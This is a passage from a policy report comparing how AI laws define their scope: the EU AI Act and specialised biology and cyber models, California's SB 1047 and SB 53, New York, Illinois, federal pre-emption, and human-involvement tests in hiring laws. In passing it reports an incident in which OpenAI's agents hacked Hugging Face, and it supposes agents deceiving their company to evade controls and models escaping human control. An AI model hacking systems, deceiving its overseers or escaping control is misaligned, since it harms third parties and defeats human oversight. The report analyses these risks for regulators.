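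Even if Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, little would change. The Arc Institute published the weights under an open licence, which exempts a provider from most of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The institute would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but neither makes a DNA model safer. Only the systemic-risk tier requires providers to test for dangerous abilities before release. The Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOPs in that tier only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it cannot place a specialised model there, however dangerous.

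A separate compute threshold for biology would cover Evo 2, but it would miss many other design tools. Researchers have widely used ProteinMPNN since 2022 to find sequences that fold into a chosen shape. It has fewer than two million parameters, so its training took a tiny fraction of 10^23 FLOPs. It also learned from protein structures, so its developers could dispute whether it was trained "primarily" on sequences.

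### Specialised cyber tools

A security company might train a model only on source code and known software flaws, so that it can find new flaws and write programs that exploit them. If the training took more than 10^23 FLOPs, the model would meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, because code counts as text. The company could argue that finding and exploiting flaws is a narrow set of tasks. If that argument succeeded, nothing in the act would require the company to test how much damage the model could do or to protect the weights from theft.

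The high-risk list would probably not cover a tool for attacking a power grid. It includes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as software that keeps a grid stable, but an attack tool is not a safety component.

This gap matters less now than the one in biology, because general-purpose models are already very good at hacking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which argues that the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities this year, and gives Anthropic's Mythos as the leading example. A model like this has to meet the systemic-risk duties, so the signatories ask for stronger enforcement and independent checks of what companies report, not for a wider definition. The gap would matter more if developers found that a small model trained only for hacking could do nearly as well.

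### Agents assembled from several models

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing programs and running them. The act does not define the term. The European Commission considers a definition unnecessary, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, together with its interface, form an AI system under Article 3(1).

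Even if the act covers an agent, it may not require anyone to examine the whole agent for systemic risk. Suppose a start-up rents three models from three companies to plan, write code and read screens. Their training took 6 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOPs. The total, 1.3 × 10^25, exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the threshold applies to each model separately, so none reaches it. Each developer must document its own model. The start-up, as the provider of an AI system, has no duty to test what the three models can do together unless it intends the system for a use on the high-risk list.

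Adding up the compute would be a poor solution, because an agent that used two large models for trivial jobs would exceed the threshold, while one that used a single model very effectively would not. A better rule would be based on what the agent can do and which accounts and tools it can reach, but the start-up can change these every week, so a regulator would have trouble keeping up.

The act works better when one company makes both the model and the agent, because the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the model's life. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what they have changed in response. EU officials are concerned about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

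Which authority enforces the act also depends on who built the system and who built its model. After the 2026 omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose model comes from the same provider or, as the European Parliament notes, from another company in the same undertaking. National authorities will usually supervise an independent start-up's agent, while the AI Office supervises the models inside it. In November 2026, the act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, discussed agents as a possible subject for its work.

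### Ordinary specialised models

Most of the models outside the category are not especially dangerous. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model that looks for faulty parts on a production line. But specialised models share some problems with general ones, such as biased training data. Companies that build on specialised models do not get the same information as companies that build on general-purpose ones, which *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls a possible missed opportunity.

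A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model is entitled to documentation about that model. If it instead buys a specialised model for ranking applications, it has to secure that information in its contract with the supplier. A large employer can probably insist on good terms, but a small software company may not be able to. Extending the documentation duty to specialised models would make the rules only modestly more demanding, but it would apply them to thousands of suppliers who now have no reason to oppose them.

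### Leaving specialised models to other laws

Waller and the three governments of 2023 would say that many of these cases do not need an AI law. A company that uses a biological model to design a drug must still put the drug through clinical trials before selling it, just as it would if a chemist had designed it. EU chemicals law requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. New product liability rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI tool sold after 9 December 2026 can seek compensation from its maker. These laws apply whatever technique caused the harm, and the agencies that enforce them know their fields better than an AI regulator would.

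Rules based on product approval or tonnage work because companies must comply with them to sell their products. Someone making a weapon does not apply for approval, and a few grams of a toxin fall far below a one-tonne threshold. Criminal law does apply to such a person. For example, a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise producing or distributing hacking programs with the intention that they be used for attacks. But a developer who publishes a model for honest reasons has no such intention, and punishing the attacker afterwards does not undo the harm.

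In biology, companies that make DNA can help prevent harm from a model's designs. Most people who want to turn a designed sequence into DNA have to order it from one of these companies, which can check whether the order resembles a known danger. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues tested this screening by using openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern. The screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

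Screening applies equally to a sequence from Evo 2, from ProteinMPNN or from a human expert, so it covers the small tools that a compute threshold misses. It is a stronger answer than drug or chemicals law, but it fails if the buyer finds a company that does not screen. Someone must also keep the screening software up to date with what the models can do, and developers of the largest biological models could help by testing them before release. Few organisations train such models above 10^23 FLOPs, so a testing duty would burden a small group, but many of them are universities, nonprofits and drug companies, whose work governments want to encourage.

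## Frontier AI bills in US states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly one year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both set the threshold for a covered model at 10^26 operations. The bills differed greatly in their duties, their penalties and the companies they affected, so comparing them gives some evidence of what a sponsor has to give up to get a frontier AI law signed.

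### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one, and take reasonable precautions. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required companies that operate large computing clusters to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

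SB 53 mainly regulates what developers disclose. A "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, so a company can comply by choosing a lenient standard and keeping to it.

The table below relies mostly on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of SB 53 and on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

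| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some expensive fine-tuned versions | Foundation models over 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | Developers, computing clusters, auditors | Developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
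| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the definition | Yearly regulations by a state agency | Yearly advice to the legislature |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |

SB 53 covers slightly more models than SB 1047 would have, because it has no cost condition. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The number of operations needed would have risen as computing got cheaper.

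The bills differ much more in their penalties. For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, and up to $60 million for a repeat. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million in either case.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, along with labour unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it.

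SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Both totals were large enough to override a veto, which takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 fell six votes short of that threshold in the Assembly. But California's legislators almost never override a veto.

### The veto message

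Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill was both too narrow and too broad. It left out "smaller, specialized models", which might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. JURIST (2024) reflected both objections in its coverage, titling its article *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* but writing in the first sentence that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad".

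The point about specialised models is sound. Training Evo 2, the DNA model from the previous section, took about a forty-fifth of the computation that SB 1047 set as its threshold for coverage. But this is a reason to add such models to the bill, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. Newsom's worry that a narrow law could give a false sense of security is a better reason to reject one.

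SB 53, which Newsom signed, is open to the same objection. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds that a covered model must have been trained on broad data and designed for "generality of output". This excludes specialised models of any size, whereas SB 1047 had no such condition and would have covered those that were large enough. Like SB 1047, SB 53 also applies regardless of how people use a model. The legislature acknowledged part of the gap, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

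The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports another criticism of SB 1047, that it would become obsolete because nobody could update its threshold to include other measures. This was not quite fair to the bill's later text. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, starting by January 2027, which made the vetoed bill easier to adapt than the law that replaced it.

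### How SB 53 narrowed during passage

The Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 votes to 0. At that stage the bill contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. In June, an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener added the disclosure duties in July.

An analysis from that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a wider bill than the one Newsom signed. It applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups, but it also added yearly independent audits from 2030. In early September Wiener changed the bill again. The committee lists the changes and explains that they were meant "to address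 opposition concerns":

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The audits disappeared.
- Models below the compute threshold left the bill.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology now makes a yearly recommendation, and only the legislature can act on it.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

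The September amendments removed large developers' smaller models from the law's coverage. In the July version, training one very large model brought a developer under the law, and the duties then applied to all of its foundation models. Suppose a company trained a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a small one with 5 × 10^24. The July version would have required it to publish risk assessments for both. The final law requires this only for the large one, even if the small one is better at writing malicious software. The July version would not have covered a small start-up's model, but it partly answered Newsom's veto message, and the amendments removed that partial answer.

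The power that the Attorney General lost was also limited. Under the July text, the Attorney General could update the definition for well-resourced developers at the frontier, but could not add poorer developers, or those far behind the frontier, without a new law. The power would have helped keep the threshold current, but it would have been much less useful for covering a danger from an unexpected kind of developer.

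Wiener also narrowed the definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report. In July, any theft of a foundation model's weights counted. Now theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have to report such an incident to California only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A stolen model could help someone build a weapon months later, and the state might not hear of the theft until then.

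### A developer with $400 million in revenue

A company that took in $400 million last year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", because the model used twice the computation the law requires. Its revenue is too low for it to be a "large frontier developer".

When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Most companies would publish this information anyway. The company must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect employees who raise concerns about such risk.

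A $400 million frontier developer does not have to write a safety framework, publish its risk assessments, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Its remaining duties are weakly enforced because the law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but the law sets no fine if the company never files its transparency report.

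The company's status depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. If it earns $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties begin in January 2028. The revenue of its affiliates also counts, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share an owner with it. If its parent company earned another $200 million, the company would already be a large frontier developer. An investor's revenue does not count if the investor has no control over the company.

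The expert group had warned against this kind of threshold. Its report, which industry groups quoted in their letter on SB 53, cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. The Institute for Law & AI also preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones. The expert group also warned that revenue thresholds could cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this problem because a company must pass the compute threshold too.

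### Which companies SB 53 covers

Few companies publish their training compute, so any list of covered developers is partly guesswork. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are probably low, since Epoch AI can only include models whose training compute it has estimated.

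| Developer | Model above 10^26? | Revenue above $500 million? | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by outside estimate | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| xAI | Yes, by outside estimate | Yes, with affiliates | Large frontier developer |
| Google, Meta, Anthropic | Unpublished, but likely | Yes | Very likely large |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably not | Lower tier at most |
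| Alibaba | Unpublished | Yes | Large if it passes 10^26 |
| DeepSeek | Not V3 | Unknown | Outside, judging by V3 |

CSIS's conclusion that SB 53 would cover only OpenAI and xAI in practice is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the law's lower tier and partly because a missing estimate does not mean that a model is small. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic counted itself among the developers the bill would govern.

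The revenue threshold can miss well-funded developers such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. A laboratory like this could afford to train a model above 10^26 operations while earning almost nothing. California would require it to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would have to publish a transparency report only if it made the model available to others. If it kept the model to itself, the most relevant duty would be to summarise the risks of internal use, but that duty applies only to large frontier developers.

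California's law mostly does not cover foreign companies that release open weights, because their models were trained with too little computation. The law does not exempt these companies, and publishing weights counts as making a model available. But DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computation, and so did Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as estimated from its size and training data. A later model may cross the threshold, but California's Attorney General would then have to enforce the law against a company in China whose model anyone could already download.

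The revenue threshold exempts few companies today, because few can pay for such a large training run without substantial income. Raising it from $100 million to $500 million therefore relieved few companies of real burdens, although start-ups and their investors may have worried about where they would stand in a few years.

### Scope, duties and the signature

Newsom's objection to the definition probably didn't decide his veto of SB 1047, since he signed SB 53, which leaves out the same small models and also exempts companies with little revenue. The bills differ far more in the duties they impose. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, while SB 53 requires disclosure. Anthropic draws the same contrast in its letter, praising disclosure requirements over "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

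The trade groups' letter also suggests that the narrower scope won over few of the organised opponents. The groups complained that SB 53 covered too few developers, and asked the legislature to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They may have sincerely believed this, but their large members also had a commercial reason to want smaller competitors covered. In the rest of the letter, they attacked the bill's duties, including the fines, the reporting deadlines and the whistleblower rules.

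Scope did matter for some companies. SB 1047 placed duties on cloud providers and SB 53 does not, which removed that industry from the dispute. The September amendments are harder to interpret because they narrowed the scope and weakened the duties at the same time. Newsom also had other reasons to sign SB 53, since his own experts had recommended much of what it contained and Congress had not passed a law of its own. The evidence is consistent with lighter duties being the main reason SB 53 became law, but two bills and one governor are too few to prove it.

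### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process in less time. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as SB 1047 did. It also covered models distilled from one of these for at least $5 million. CSIS suggests that legislators added the second group because of DeepSeek, whose inexpensive R1 model had alarmed American companies in January 2025.

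Naming distillation was an unreliable way to cover cheap models. Much of R1's ability came from reinforcement learning, so the clause might not have covered the model that prompted it. A developer could also have avoided the clause by using another method to make a small model powerful.

New York's bill as introduced required independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but the signed law does neither. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, a common practice in New York that lets the governor rewrite a bill without vetoing it.

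New York's amended law largely follows California's SB 53. It uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, no longer mentions distillation, no longer bans dangerous releases, and limits fines to $1 million and $3 million. A company that spent $150 million on training but earned only $50 million would have had the main duties under the earlier version but not under the final one. The amendments widened only the definition of a catastrophe, by lowering the number of casualties from 100 to 50 and adding harm from models that escape human control. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much stricter than California's 15 days.

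### Illinois and the bills that followed

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definitions are nearly identical to those in California's and New York's laws. But it requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither of the other states requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

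Less than a year after Wiener dropped audits from SB 53, Illinois legislators overwhelmingly passed a bill requiring them, with support from OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI sees the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. By 2026 the large developers already had to comply with California's law, so accepting the same definition in Illinois added little burden, and legislators could concentrate on the duties. This supports passing a narrow law first, although the Illinois law strengthened the duties without broadening the definition.

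A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same revenue threshold as California. Michigan's HB 4668 uses a spending threshold instead. According to CSIS, it covers a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer spent over $100 million on such models in the previous 12 months. This would cover a laboratory that spends $300 million of investors' money and earns nothing. Spending is also closer to what the law is meant to address, because it measures how much AI a company is building. However, revenue is easier to check, since companies already report it to the tax authorities, while a company that trains on its own chips has to estimate what each training run cost. Neither bill had become law by June 2026.

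### California's first review of its definitions

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law applies to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check whether it does. It can recommend measures other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities.

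The California Department of Technology invited comments on the review until the end of May 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the state had no report of them on file, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The review's wording favours a narrow definition. The department must keep "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced" companies and "frontier model" aimed at the frontier. It could do this by raising the compute threshold as models grow, which would remove older models from the law's coverage. A recommendation to add a category for small biological models would be harder to reconcile with these instructions.

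Without waiting for the review, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow the development of AI, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). If these efforts produce binding standards, California will have adopted the kind of duties that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

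### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remained in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

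Two proposals in Congress would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend some state laws for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Supporters of strict rules would get stricter duties than any state has enacted, and companies would no longer face different rules in different states.

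States may already be supplying much of that uniformity. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would extend Illinois's audits well beyond Illinois. SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where this serves the law's purpose, and lets developers meet California's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

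A pre-emption clause also has to define its scope. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the House draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". This clearly covers a duty to write a safety framework for training, and probably doesn't cover a rule on how employers use hiring software. SB 53's transparency report is harder to classify because it is due when a developer releases a model, after most of the development is over.

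The clause could also suspend state duties for developers that the federal duties do not cover. For example, Congress could require safety frameworks only from developers with more than $1 billion in revenue, but suspend every state law on model development. A developer with $700 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework in California today. Under the federal law, it would not have to publish one anywhere in the United States.

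## Automated decisions and the human-involvement test

California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it regulate companies that train very large models. Other state and city laws regulate decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, where the software is often small. These laws have to specify how much of the decision the software must make for the law to apply. One employer may let a program reject applicants by itself, while another may only glance at the program's score before an interview. A human-involvement test is a scope definition that depends on this difference. Diplomats in Geneva are arguing over a similar test for weapons.

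The broadest definition, used in the law that created New York City's 2018 task force, covers any software that assists a decision. Colorado's 2024 AI law used a narrower one, covering software that is a "substantial factor" in a decision. New York City's law on hiring tools applies only to software used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The narrowest definition, used in California's privacy rules, covers only software that replaces human decision-making.

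"Substantially assist" sounds about as broad as "substantial factor", but New York City's regulator defined it much more narrowly. The table shows how each formula would apply to a program that scores job applicants. It uses Colorado's current wording and the detailed rules in New York City and California.

| How the employer uses the score | Assists | Colorado | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
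| It counts for less than the interview | Covered | Covered if it affects the outcome | Not covered | Not covered |
| It counts for more than anything else, and a recruiter studies each file | Covered | Covered if it affects the outcome | Covered | Not covered |
| A recruiter approves every recommendation unread | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| No person takes part | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

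As written, all of these laws still cover the program when a recruiter approves everything without reading it, but an outsider cannot easily tell that recruiter from one who studies each file.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" to score, classify or recommend people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

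The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 47 divided by 48, or about 0.98. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio as long as the employer publishes the result.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to write the detailed rules. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says that a tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion in only three cases:

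- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered output that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion. The second draft removed that word. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, warned that employers would describe every decision as a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor outweighed the others. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the department to go further and keep only the first case.

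At a January 2023 hearing, seven of the ten speakers said the department's reading was too narrow, according to HR Brew's *NYC's bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023). Council member Selvena Brooks-Powers said "human decision-making always has some role to play in the hiring process". The department kept all three cases but did not restore "modify".

The final rule became wider in one respect, covering any method of prediction or classification in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. It therefore includes logistic regression, whose status under the EU AI Act is unclear. But the wider coverage matters little if an employer can avoid the law by changing how much it relies on the result.

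Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30 percent of the weight, and the interview and references 35 percent each. Ana gets 90 from the tool and 70 on each of the other two. Ben gets 50 from the tool and 74 on each of the others. The tool changes who gets the job, because Ben would win without it but Ana wins by 76 to 66.8 with it. The employer can still argue that the law doesn't apply, because the score had the lowest weight and didn't overrule a conclusion anyone had already reached. If the score had 40 percent of the weight and the other two had 30 percent each, the tool would need an audit.

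The rule is stricter about early screening. The department gives the example of a tool that screens résumés before interviews, which needs an audit even though a person makes the final choice among the remaining applicants.

### A compliance study without a denominator

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits.

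About 95 percent of the employers had no audit on their websites, but the study cannot show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Or it may be breaking the law, for instance by withholding an audit it has paid for. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot interpret a missing audit because they do not know whether the employer needed one.

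The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which is unknown. The 18 posted audits would mean a rate of 45 percent if 40 employers used such tools, but only 7.5 percent if 240 did. The students could not ask employers to show how they weighted each score, and the law gives job applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. One employer in the sample posted an audit but argued in a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

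The published audits are probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators usually suspect discrimination. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Posting a bad result can invite a lawsuit under federal discrimination law, so employers with the worst tools have the most reason to decide that they are exempt.

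The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students looked only a few months after enforcement began. More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024. However, the larger count does not show how many employers were required to publish an audit.

### The state's audit of enforcement

A regulator can demand records that students can't, so better enforcement might have solved the problem. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's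 auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The department therefore reviewed companies that accepted that the law applied to them, but not those that had decided it didn't. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

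The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department relies on complaints, and applicants will rarely complain if they do not know that a tool has scored them. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The changes should improve the quality of posted audits, but they will do less to identify employers that should have posted an audit and did not.

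### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried a wider test in SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 while expressing reservations. The act covered any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan or home. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The act required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

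The act never took effect. It drew immediate criticism for its breadth, its uncertainty and its burden on business, according to Byte Back (2026). Legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) adds that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, and that President Trump's order against state AI laws also complicated matters.

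Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. Both chambers had passed it by May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so Colorado has neither law in force in late 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement.

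The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) now covers software only if its output would "materially influence" a decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The 2024 act required only that the output could alter the outcome. The new test is harder to prove, but it would still cover the tool that got Ana the job.

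The new law covers more kinds of software than the old one. It applies to technology that processes personal data and "uses computation", whether or not anyone would call it AI. Its limits come mostly from a long list of exclusions, including advertising, tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

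The law does not count "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" as consequential decisions. If the law applied to the city in the earlier example, the benefits office could argue that its fraud scorer, the most harmful of its programs, was exempt. If a clerk had to interpret the spreadsheet's totals, the office could argue that the spreadsheet was exempt too.

Colorado cut the duties more than the scope. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the related risk-management duties. Companies must instead tell people that they use such software, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days and offer a way to correct personal data. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the law still applies broadly. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes the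 bill as having passed with broad bipartisan support. As with SB 53, lighter duties probably did more than narrower wording to win agreement, although the lawsuit and the approaching deadline also gave legislators a reason to compromise.

### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which regulates automated decision-making under the state's consumer privacy law, moved much further towards a narrow definition. Its draft covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, meaning that the technology's output was a key factor in a person's decision. The draft excluded spreadsheets and similar tools unless they did one of these things, so it would have covered a company that used spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to fire.

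StateScoop reports that industry groups and Governor Newsom urged the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) not to regulate too heavily. The agency revised its rules on automated decisions in spring 2025. The final text covers only technology that processes personal information and is used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

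CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the agency's staff expected the revised version to exclude about 90 percent of the businesses that the earlier one covered. They estimated that first-year compliance costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million. The new wording was only one cause. The agency also dropped duties for companies that profile people only to target advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

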